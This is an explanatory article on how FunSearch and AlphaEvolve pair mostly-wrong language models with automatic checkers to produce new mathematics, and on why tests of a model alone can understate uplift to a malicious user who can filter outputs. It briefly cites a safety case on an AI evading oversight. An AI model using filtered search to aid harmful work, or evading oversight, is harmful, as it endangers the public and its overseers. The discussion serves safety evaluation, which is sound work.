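# FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and what automatic checking of AI proposals shows about misuse

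## Why might a model that usually fails still help someone do harm?

An AI discovery system pairs a language model with an automatic checker. The model writes many candidate solutions to a problem, usually as computer programs or mathematical proofs. The checker tests each one, and the system keeps those that do well. Most candidates are wrong, but Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) still produced new mathematics and better algorithms this way. This matters to AI safety because developers have often justified releasing a model by arguing that it is too weak to cause serious harm, mainly on the evidence that it fails certain tests.

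A model that gets a harmful task wrong 99 times in 100 can still help someone who can easily recognise the right answer. That person needs the answer only once, and a hundred tries will contain it once on average. The other 99 tries just use some computing time. Someone who has the same model but can't tell the good answer from the bad ones ends up with a hundred answers and no reason to trust any of them. On a test that allows one try per question, the model scores about 1 percent, and its developer may call it incapable.

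### A harmless example

A bookkeeper wants a program that converts the dates on 40,000 invoices from a dozen formats into one. She can't write it herself, but she has 500 invoices that a colleague has already converted by hand.

She asks a language model for the program several hundred times. The model is the *generator*, and each program it writes is a candidate. A short script runs every candidate on the 500 invoices and compares the output with the colleague's work. That script is the *evaluator*, a procedure that tests or scores a candidate without a person judging it, often called an oracle or a verifier in the literature. If one candidate in a hundred is right, the generator's *success rate*, or p, is 0.01.

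Her script could report whether all 500 dates came out right, which is a pass/fail check, or how many did, which is a *graded score*. With a graded score, she can see that a program with 480 correct dates is a better starting point for the next attempt than one with 90. Either kind of evaluator can accept a wrong candidate, which is called a *false pass*. For example, a program might convert all 500 dates correctly but garble every invoice from a year that the sample doesn't cover.

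The colleague might also write the code that opens and saves the files, and leave only the date conversion to the model. Human-written code around the part that the model fills in is called a *skeleton*. When the bookkeeper has a skeleton, a sample of finished work and a checking script as well as the model, it is no longer obvious how much the model contributed to the result. One way to find out is to rerun the process with one component removed, which is called an *ablation*.

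What she gains from the model overall is her *uplift*: how much more she can do with it than with the other tools available to her. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, apply the same idea to harmful tasks and define uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of the person with the model) / (performance of the person alone)

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio that divides how well a person does with the model by how well the person does alone, with a search engine and ordinary software. A value of 1 means the model added nothing. If the person could not do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that a previously incapable person has become capable. They also propose a second ratio, which divides by the better result of the person alone or the model alone.

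The bookkeeper's case shows why the second ratio is useful. Alone, she succeeds 0 percent of the time, and the model succeeds 1 percent of the time with one try. With three hundred independent candidates, the chance that at least one is right is about 95 percent, and if her script never passes a wrong candidate, she will find it. Together they do about 95 times better than the model alone with one try, and most of that gain comes from discarding wrong candidates. *Filtered uplift* is the uplift a person gets from a mostly wrong model by keeping only the outputs that pass a check.

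Vaccaro and colleagues want every study of uplift to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They object that current safety tests mostly examine the model's outputs in isolation. In the bookkeeper's case, such a test would have produced only the 1 percent figure.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

Filtering helps only if checking an answer takes much less work than finding one, which is true of many problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of a university that must choose 100 of 400 applicants for dormitory places, without accepting both students in any pair on the dean's list. A computer can check a proposed group of 100 almost instantly by comparing its 4,950 pairs with that list. Finding a valid group by trying every possibility is hopeless, because there are more ways to choose 100 students from 400 than there are atoms in the known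 universe.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains those it can also solve quickly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most researchers think they differ, but nobody has proved it.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a verifier can solve a problem by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap between solving and checking is the amount of search required. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes the crudest version, which draws random strings of text and submits each to the verifier. If the answer is a particular string of ten lower-case letters, this takes about 141 trillion draws on average. With a model that guesses the string once in a hundred tries, it takes about a hundred.

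A low success rate can mislead mainly because it doesn't show how the model compares with the alternatives. Someone who has an evaluator to check proposals automatically might otherwise have to guess blindly or pay a person to guess slowly. A 1% success rate would be terrible on an exam, but it can be very good compared with either of those options.

People who use AI for honest work reason this way all the time. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, calls generative AI "notoriously unreliable" but argues that this is acceptable wherever checking is far easier than generating. A proposed solution to a differential equation can be checked by substituting it into the equation, and a claimed factorisation of a huge number by multiplying the factors. The check works the same way however the solution was produced and however many bad ones came before it. This reasoning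 holds whether or not the user has good intentions.

Whether checking a solution is easier than producing one depends on the task. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* also concludes that whether generating is harder than verifying depends on how hard it is to verify a solution to the particular task. The claim that checking is easier than solving is weaker than it first sounds, because it is safest for problems that people picked for being easy to check.

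Many real tasks have no exact check, only someone's rough judgement of quality. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, selecting outputs by such a judgement raises the expected quality of those kept but doesn't guarantee that any of them are correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026), citing Stroebl and colleagues, warns that methods relying on verification being better than generation are fragile when the verifier is imperfect.

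There is some evidence that a second language model, or the same one, could do the checking. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions step by step, with human annotators supplying the correct verdicts. All three judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. This comparison somewhat overstates their skill at checking, since random guessing gets a right-or-wrong verdict correct half the time but almost never produces a line of valid mathematics. The result also comes from mathematics, where a careful reader can settle whether a step follows, so it doesn't show that a model can judge whether a physical procedure would work.

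### The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous

Developers can present their reasons for releasing a model in a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The developer states the objectives (for example, that the yearly probability of a disaster stays below some figure), argues that the system meets them, supplies evidence, and specifies the conditions under which all this holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise.

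Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people in these industries began to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough to make a plant or a vehicle safe. Critics say safety cases can create false confidence because a good one is so hard to write and review. For AI, they are still partly an ambition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star".

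The simplest thing to argue in a safety case is that the system couldn't do the harm if it tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an *inability argument* and illustrate it with a robber and a diamond: the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant. If the diamond were safe because the robber was in jail, that would be a control argument, which relies on restrictions around the system. An inability argument has to hold with every restriction gone, even if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and alter. Its standard structure has six steps:

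1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the part of the attacker, identifies strategies that users or the AI systems themselves could follow to cause an unacceptable outcome.
2. The red team designs *proxy tasks*. These are safer test tasks, chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The AI systems fail the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at those tasks (for example on demonstrations by people who can do them).
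4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have.
5. The systems will go on failing for as long as the safety case applies, even as they learn or as people modify them.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and AI systems it stands in for.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contains an inability argument for cyberattacks. It considers a person without technical expertise who wants to attack critical infrastructure. The developer must show that the model does not raise this person's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly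 or implicitly.

Developers of the strongest models are losing the option of arguing that their models can't do serious harm, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, announced the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so the case for releasing it has to rest on safeguards. Inability arguments still matter for weaker models and for other kinds of harm, and they matter most for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't recall those models.

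### The model alone, and the model with a checker

The requirement that the AI systems fail the proxy tasks concerns the systems themselves. The bookkeeper succeeded by combining a model with a script, and a test of the model alone would have missed this. One of the illustrative proxy tasks in Clymer and colleagues requires more than 50 percent accuracy on a set of questions about bioweapon development, so a model that gets 30 percent fails. How useful those correct answers are to a malicious user depends on whether the user can tell which ones they are. For questions of this kind the user may well be unable to, but the score doesn't measure that.

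Under their requirement that the red team be good enough, Clymer and colleagues consider the software that users might build around a model, which they call "scaffolding". They concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task. The developer must therefore either argue that improvements in scaffolding will be too small to matter, or watch for them and withdraw the model if necessary. The second option works only while the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) remain secure. Clymer and colleagues also recommend a margin of safety, in which the developer shows that the model can't manage even much easier versions of the dangerous task.

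Filtering is unlikely to help when a model is far from being able to do a task, because no evaluator can pick out a right answer that the model never writes. The risk comes from models that usually fail but sometimes succeed. If one model succeeds once in a hundred tries and another once in ten billion, both could easily score zero on a test of fifty questions with one try each. But a person with a fast evaluator would need only about a hundred tries on average to get a right answer from the first model, compared with about ten billion from the second.

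Other writers have seen parts of this problem. Goemans and colleagues point out that a technically skilled attacker could build an agent around the model and might achieve more with it than by using the model directly, so developers should test this arrangement separately. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample safety case in which the developer allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and better prompts. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who describe Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, say it is naive to infer that outsiders can't cause real harm just because the company's testers couldn't cause proxy harm, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case about whether an AI could evade oversight, and lists the abilities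 that scaffolding, tools and memory might add to the tested model as an open weakness of high severity. That case concerned stealth by the AI rather than misuse by a person, but there too the developer tested a different system from the one people will use.

It is well known in the safety literature that a model can achieve more with an evaluator than on its own, but there are few estimates of how much more. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are well-documented examples. Each paired a generator that was usually wrong with an evaluator, and got results that the generator could not dependably produce alone. Their developers also chose problems where a computer could score an answer quickly and accurately. Somebody planning harm has less choice, and may face a task where the only real test is slow, expensive, conspicuous or inaccurate. The two systems therefore show that filtering can work for some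 problems, but how far this applies to misuse remains an open question.

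## How did FunSearch get new mathematics out of mostly wrong programs?

FunSearch, short for searching in the function space, looks for code that builds a solution, whereas most computer searches look for the solution directly. A language model writes short programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the system gives some of the best ones back to the model to improve. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used FunSearch to break records on a well-known open problem.

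The generator was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 model with extra training on computer code but no special training on the problems in the paper. The team chose a fast model over a slower, better one because the method needs so many samples. Codey was weak by today's standards. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, note that AI has since solved some important open problems autonomously. They also quote Alex Novikov of the FunSearch team, who calls the models of the time "very simple" and says they had no advanced knowledge of the problem. Omar Fawzi (2026), another member of the team, writes in his lecture slides, *FunSearch*, that asking the model directly for an answer does not work.

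### The cap set problem

Each of the nine points in a three-by-three grid has two coordinates, which can be 0, 1 or 2. A line that leaves the grid on one side comes back in on the other. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their second coordinates do too. The grid has 12 lines.

A *cap set* is a set of points that contains no complete line. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding any of the other five points would complete a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1), because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 in both coordinates. No cap set on this grid can have more than four points.

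The problem is to find the largest cap set when the points have more coordinates. The mathematician Terence Tao once called it "perhaps my favourite open question". With four coordinates there are 81 points, one for each card in the game Set, and a cap set is a collection of cards with no valid "set" in it. The largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six coordinates. With eight, there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to try them all.

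Checking a proposed answer is easy. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can go through every pair and look up whether the third point is also in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in a moment.

### How a few lines of code become a cap set

Codey never had to write out a cap set. The team wrote a skeleton and left one function in it for the model to fill in, called `priority`. This function takes a point and returns a number, and points with higher numbers get considered earlier. The skeleton does the rest:

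1. It computes the priority of every point on the grid.
2. It adds the available point with the highest priority to the set.
3. It rules out every point that would complete a line with the new point and one already in the set.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no points are available.

This is a greedy algorithm, meaning it takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back. The evaluator then counts the points in the finished set to get the score.

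The search began with a function that gave every point a priority of 0. The skeleton takes tied points in numerical order. On the three-by-three grid, it adds (0,0) and then (0,1), which rules out (0,2). It then adds (1,0), which rules out (2,0) and (2,2), and (1,1), which rules out (1,2) and (2,1). No points are left to add, so the result is the four-point cap set above.

In n dimensions, the trivial function produces the 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. That is the maximum in two dimensions, but in three it gives 8 points and the maximum is 9. In eight dimensions it gives 256, about half the previous record. The table lists these figures alongside the grid sizes and records from Fawzi's slides.

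| Dimensions | Points on the grid | Lines | Trivial priority function | Best before FunSearch | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 117 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,080 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 6,561 | about 7 million | 256 | 496 | 512 |

As Fawzi points out, this skeleton guarantees that the output is a cap set, so a bad priority function can only produce a small one. The model could therefore be wrong about almost everything without an invalid set passing as valid, as long as its code ran and left the skeleton alone. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) present a version of FunSearch they built for working mathematicians. They expect the method to be most useful in cases like this, where the model's code can be imprecise because a rigorous procedure oversees it.

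This is a strange way to build a cap set, because the function ranks every point in advance, regardless of which points are already in the set. Ellenberg and colleagues compare it to a chess engine that ranks all possible moves before the game and then always plays the highest-ranked legal one. Such an engine would play very badly. The original team tried giving the function the current set as input and got no better results.

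### The search loop

FunSearch keeps its programs in a database with ten separate populations, called islands. Every island starts with a copy of the trivial function. The system then repeats these steps, with many copies running in parallel:

1. The database picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts both programs into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first. It names them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the opening line of an empty function called `priority_v2`.
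3. The model continues the text, which means writing the body of `priority_v2`. It does this four times for each prompt.
4. An evaluator runs each new function inside the skeleton. It does so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the code off the internet and stops it after a set time (30 seconds for cap sets).
5. The evaluator discards functions that crash, run out of time or memory, or return something invalid. It also discards functions that merely call one of the earlier versions.
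6. The remaining functions go back to the same island with their scores, and can appear in later prompts.

The prompt contains very little mathematics. It looks like a file in which someone has improved a function once and is about to improve it again. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and that more than two added little. They think the model can spot patterns across the two programs and generalise them.

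Every four hours the system deletes all the programs on the five of its ten islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of these islands with just the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This helps because a population can get stuck when all its programs are variations on one fairly good idea and no small change improves them. The islands are in effect ten smaller experiments, and the promising ones get more time.

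The choice of programs within an island also follows a formula. The database groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and picks group i, whose score is s_i, with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. It starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island takes in 30,000 programs, and then jumps back to 0.1. If the score is simply the size of the cap set, a group with one extra point is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked, even when T is at its highest. Selection this strong can quickly fill an island with descendants of a few programs, so keeping the islands separate matters.

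The team typically ran 15 samplers, which are copies of the model that write code, and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. The results in the paper took on the order of a million samples. According to IFLScience, Pushmeet Kohli, a co-author of the paper, told MIT Technology Review that many of the model's suggestions would be nonsensical, some sensible and a few truly inspired. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that the model produced a winning program only after a long sequence of suggestions, with an evolutionary algorithm selecting which ones to build on.

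FunSearch builds each candidate from earlier ones that did well, whereas the bookkeeper's candidates were independent, so the search relies on a graded score. A pass/fail check for "more than 496 points" would have rejected a function that produces 450 points along with one that produces 256, leaving the search nothing to build on. When the team turned off this feedback on a related problem by sampling only from the starting prompt, the search missed its target.

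### A record in eight dimensions

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous best had 496. Only 4 of the 140 runs found one that large. A single run would have had a 97 percent chance of missing the record, even with all the sampling and checking inside it.

The result is also hard to reproduce with little compute. Ellenberg and colleagues tried seven newer models on the same problem with eight short runs each, and no run got beyond 448 points, even though the models may have seen the record-breaking program in their training data. On all three problems they tested, the best of eight short runs beat a single long run that used about six times as much text as the eight together. They suggest this is because the model is too strongly influenced by its own earlier choices, which keep coming back in the prompt.

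The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes how the team worked out the structure of the 512 points, which they could do because FunSearch had produced a program as well as a list of points. The skeleton had first added 128 points with no zero coordinates, then 256 with exactly four nonzero coordinates, then 128 with exactly five. The code also compared coordinates at mirrored positions, which suggested a rule for which points belonged. The researchers used both clues to write an explicit construction by hand. It closely resembled the Hill cap, a 112-point set in six dimensions known since 1973.

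Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, has since made that connection exact with a procedure that turns a suitable cap set into a larger one in two more dimensions. If the original has s points, and c of them are zero in two chosen coordinates, the new set has 4(s + c) points. The Hill cap has s = 112 and c = 16, so the new set has 512 points, and it is the FunSearch set up to a change of coordinates. Classical methods could therefore have produced the record, although nobody had found it that way. In November 2026 Holden still listed 512 as the best known size in eight dimensions. His new record in nine dimensions, a set of 1,104 points, contains two copies of the FunSearch set.

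### The symmetry that people noticed

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the *capacity* is the limit of c_n^(1/n) as n grows. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. The 512-point set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, which is weaker than the Hill cap's older bound of 112^(1/6), or about 2.20. The best bound before FunSearch was 2.2180, which came from a different kind of object called an *admissible set*.

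An admissible set is a recipe for combining small cap sets into very large ones. It consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, all of the same length and with the same number of nonzero entries. No two strings may have their nonzero entries in the same positions. Any three strings must have some position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. For strings of length 12 with seven nonzero entries, the set can have at most 792 members, one for each choice of seven positions. FunSearch found a full set of 792 in three of five runs, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

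A standard solver for logical constraints did not find the full set, even though the team ran 1,024 copies of it in parallel for at least 50 hours each and added constraints that a mathematician had devised for the purpose.

To understand what the winning function was doing, the researchers ran FunSearch again with a score that also subtracted a millionth of a point for every string that outranked a member of the set but didn't get in. This favoured functions that described the set more directly and so were easier to read. In the resulting code, the researchers noticed that the 12 positions fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group left the priority unchanged.

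The researchers checked the finished set and found that it had the same symmetry, which was not guaranteed because the skeleton also rejects strings that break the rules. Fewer than 1 percent of full sets of this size are symmetric in this way, but all three that FunSearch found were. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to a preference for short programs, since a symmetric set takes less code to describe.

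The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and rewrote the skeleton to look only for those. For strings of length 24, the general skeleton would list 3^24 strings, about 282 billion. The symmetric one uses only seven patterns for each of the eight groups of three entries, which gives 7^8 combinations, about 5.8 million. The new search found a full set of 3,003 strings of length 15 (in two of five runs), then a partial set of 43,596 strings of length 21, then one of 237,984 strings of length 24. These raised the bound in turn to 2.2194, 2.2200 and 2.2202.

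Most of the improvement in the bound therefore came after people read the output and changed the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues present this as a model for how mathematicians could use such a system, in which the system produces solutions and people use what they notice in them to narrow the search.

The team called the result the largest improvement in 20 years, which is true, but progress had been very slow. FunSearch raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2202, closing less than half a percent of the gap to the best upper bound, about 2.7551. *X-evolve* (2025), another system that combines a language model with evolutionary search, later reached 2.2203 with strings of length 27. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved a bound of 2.2292 with a different kind of construction. Lu's improvement over FunSearch's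 bound is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement over 2.2180.

### Packing bins

The team also tried FunSearch on a practical problem, online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The same problem comes up when a data centre assigns computing jobs to machines. Two simple rules are in common use. *First fit* puts each item into the first bin with enough room, and *best fit* puts it into the fullest bin that still has room.

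For bin packing, the model's function took an item and the remaining space in each bin, and returned a score for every bin. The skeleton put the item into the bin with the highest score. The search started from best fit. The evaluator ran each candidate on simulated batches of items and counted the bins used.

Each batch had 10,000 items, with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling workloads. First fit used 4.20 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and best fit used 3.90 percent more. The rules from ten FunSearch runs used an average of 0.44 percent more, and all ten beat both standard rules. For a batch with a theoretical minimum of 1,000 bins, the FunSearch rules would use about 1,004 on average and best fit about 1,039.

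Several of the new FunSearch rules put an item into a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise put it in a bin that will have useful space left over. In one set of test problems, where the bins hold 150 units and the smallest item is 20, best fit often leaves gaps of 18 or 19 units that nothing can fill.

This result is more limited than the one on cap sets. A cap set of 512 points will always be correct, but a packing rule that does well on simulated batches may do badly on other kinds. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) notes that FunSearch and later systems considered only two distributions of item sizes. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested such rules on a much wider range of problems and found that most of those from language models did not carry over to distributions unlike their training examples. FunSearch's Weibull rule ranked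 tenth on average, although another of the rules came second on the independent datasets. The search had produced a rule for the one kind of batch on which the evaluator measured performance.

### What the people contributed

The researchers chose problems that suited the method, wrote the evaluators and the skeletons, and found the symmetry. According to Fawzi, choosing a good skeleton is crucial.

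Ellenberg and colleagues show how much depends on such choices. In one of their test problems, the goal is to place as many points as possible on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The natural skeleton starts with an empty grid and adds points in order of priority. They also tried starting with a full grid and removing points until no isosceles triangles remained. The two tasks are mathematically equivalent, but the functions FunSearch evolved for the second did worse on average than removing points at random. Building a symmetry into the skeleton helped, as it had with admissible sets. On a 32-by-32 grid, it raised the best result from 46 points to 52, out of a possible 56.

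The model's contribution also depended on its training data. When Ellenberg and colleagues asked for a function that recognises prime numbers, the correct program often appeared in the first generation. FunSearch had much more trouble recognising numbers that are five less than a prime, although that task is hardly more complex. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubted that the model used much context about the problem, and saw it as a source of varied, syntactically correct code "with occasionally interesting ideas".

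The FunSearch paper lists three things that a problem needs for the method to work well: an efficient evaluator, a score that shows how much better one candidate is than another, and a program skeleton with a separate part for the model to write. In 2023 the researchers considered theorem proving out of reach for this method because they didn't see how to give a half-finished proof a useful score.

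## What did AlphaEvolve add?

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built after FunSearch, runs the same loop of writing, scoring and improving programs. But the model can change far more code, and a single test can take hours. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems along these lines:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model changes | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
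| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Model | Small, with no gain from a larger one | The best available, with a clear gain |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions, background reading |
| Scores | One | Several |

The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and puts markers around the parts that the model may change. The rest is the skeleton. The model usually replies by quoting a passage of the current program and giving the text that should replace it, so it doesn't have to rewrite the whole program to change a few lines. For very short programs, the user can ask for a full rewrite.

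AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast, to write most of the proposed code, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced a better idea. Their prompts could include equations, research papers and the results of earlier tests. The system could also evolve the instructions in the prompt, keeping the useful ones in a separate database.

Scoring programs in several ways helps even when the user cares about only one score. Novikov and colleagues suggest that this is because programs that excel in different ways tend to be built differently, so showing the model a mixture leads to more varied proposals. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to capture in code, such as simplicity.

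### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer samples than FunSearch, it can use more computing time on each one. Novikov and colleagues say it can use about 100 hours per candidate. At that rate, three thousand candidates would take 300,000 hours, slightly less than a million candidates would take at FunSearch's limit of 20 minutes each.

An *evaluation cascade* lowers the cost of testing programs. The user orders the tests from easiest to hardest. Each new program first runs on a small case, which exposes broken code. It moves on to a harder test only if it has done well enough on all the earlier ones, so few programs reach the most expensive tests.

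Suppose the full test takes 100 hours and a quick one takes an hour. Running the full test on 1,000 programs would take 100,000 hours. If the quick test eliminates 95 percent of them, the quick tests take 1,000 hours and the full tests on the remaining 50 take 5,000, for a total of 6,000. This makes a generator that is usually wrong practical to use, because most of its mistakes take one hour to reject instead of 100. The quick test can let through many bad programs, since the full test will catch them. Rejecting good ones is a bigger problem, because a program that does poorly on small cases but brilliantly on large ones would never reach the full test.

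Another way to save computing time is to speed up the checker itself. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for structures that can be used to prove that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. Checking each structure was slow, so AlphaEvolve also found a way to do it 10,000 times faster. Because the faster checker might contain mistakes, the researchers verified the final structures with the original brute-force program. One structure applies to the problem of splitting a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Guaranteeing at least 98.7 percent of the best possible result is now known to be NP-hard, which means no fast method is likely to exist. The previous threshold was 98.83 percent.

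### Counting multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the product of two 2×2 matrices, A and B, combines a row of A with a column of B. The top-left entry, for example, is a11·b11 + a12·b21. There are four entries with two multiplications each, so the usual method takes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

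- m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
- m3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
- m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

The top-right entry of the answer is m3 + m5, which expands to a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The middle terms cancel and leave a11·b12 + a12·b22, which is correct. The other three entries work similarly.

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions where the usual one uses four. It is still faster for large matrices, because the entries can themselves be matrices, and multiplying two large matrices takes far more work than adding them. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method then multiplies seven pairs of blocks with seven multiplications each, for a total of 49, compared with 64 for the usual method.

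All methods of this kind have the same form:

AB = Σ L_s(A) · R_s(B) · P_s, for s = 1 to r

L_s(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, and R_s(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B. Their product is the only multiplication counted in the term. P_s is a grid of weights that sets how much of that product is added to each entry of the answer. The whole list of terms is a *decomposition*, and its *rank* r is the number of terms, and therefore of multiplications. Strassen's 2×2 method has rank 7.

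A rank-48 decomposition for multiplying 4×4 matrices consists of 2,304 weights. It is correct if the weights satisfy 4,096 equations, each of which adds up 48 products of three weights. In 64 of the equations the total must be 1, and in the rest it must be 0. A computer can check this almost instantly, but finding the weights is very hard. Even for 3×3 matrices, nobody knows the lowest possible rank.

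### How a search program earned its score

The language models didn't write the 2,304 weights. They wrote programs to search for them. The starting program used gradient descent, a standard technique that begins with random weights, measures the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it, over and over. AlphaEvolve could change almost any part of this, including how the error was measured. The evaluator then scored each new program as follows:

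1. It ran the program on several matrix sizes, with a number of random starting points for each.
2. It rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number.
3. It checked whether the rounded weights formed an exact decomposition.
4. It recorded the lowest rank the program had reached for each size, and the share of starting points that had reached it.

That share made the score much more informative. If two programs both reach rank 49, one from 30% of its starting points and the other from 80%, the second is probably the better one to build on.

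The rounding matters because gradient descent produces approximate weights, such as 0.4998, and a set of such weights can have a tiny error without any exact solution nearby. Rounding the weights, for example from 0.4998 to 0.5, makes it possible to check the equations exactly, so numerical error can't cause a false pass.

The researchers also asked in the prompt for programs that would produce values near whole and half numbers. The winning program did this by penalizing other values more heavily as the run went on. It also added random noise and occasionally overwrote weights at random to help the search escape dead ends. These changes built up over 15 rounds of edits.

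### From 49 to 48

AlphaEvolve found a decomposition of rank 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which can involve the square root of −1. The method also works for ordinary matrices, although its weights are complex. Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds when the blocks are nested. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the usual method needs about 1.07 billion multiplications, Strassen's needs 282 million and the new one needs 255 million.

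AlphaEvolve lowered the best known rank for 14 combinations of matrix sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, it only matched the existing records.

Novikov and colleagues describe the 4×4 result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. They note that other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications, but those methods aren't decompositions of this kind and can't be nested to handle larger matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had also reached 47 multiplications in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1.

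It's also doubtful that AlphaEvolve was the first to find a complex method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, credit Igor Kaporin with one in 2024, though they prove that his has no equivalent version in real numbers. AlphaEvolve's method does have a real version. A month after its release, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, converted it to one whose weights are all ordinary fractions. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first complex method using 48 multiplications, and lists 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem.

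A method with fewer multiplications isn't necessarily faster. The first version with fractions needed 315 additions and other simple operations at each step. By October 2026, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, had reduced this to 204. Their formulas count all operations equally and compare the new method with Winograd's variant of Strassen's, which needs 15 additions and subtractions instead of 18. The version with 315 needs fewer operations in total than Winograd's variant only for matrices with more than about 2 × 10^17 rows, while the version with 204 does so above about a million rows. AlphaEvolve's evaluator had counted only multiplications, so the search did not favor methods with fewer of the other operations.

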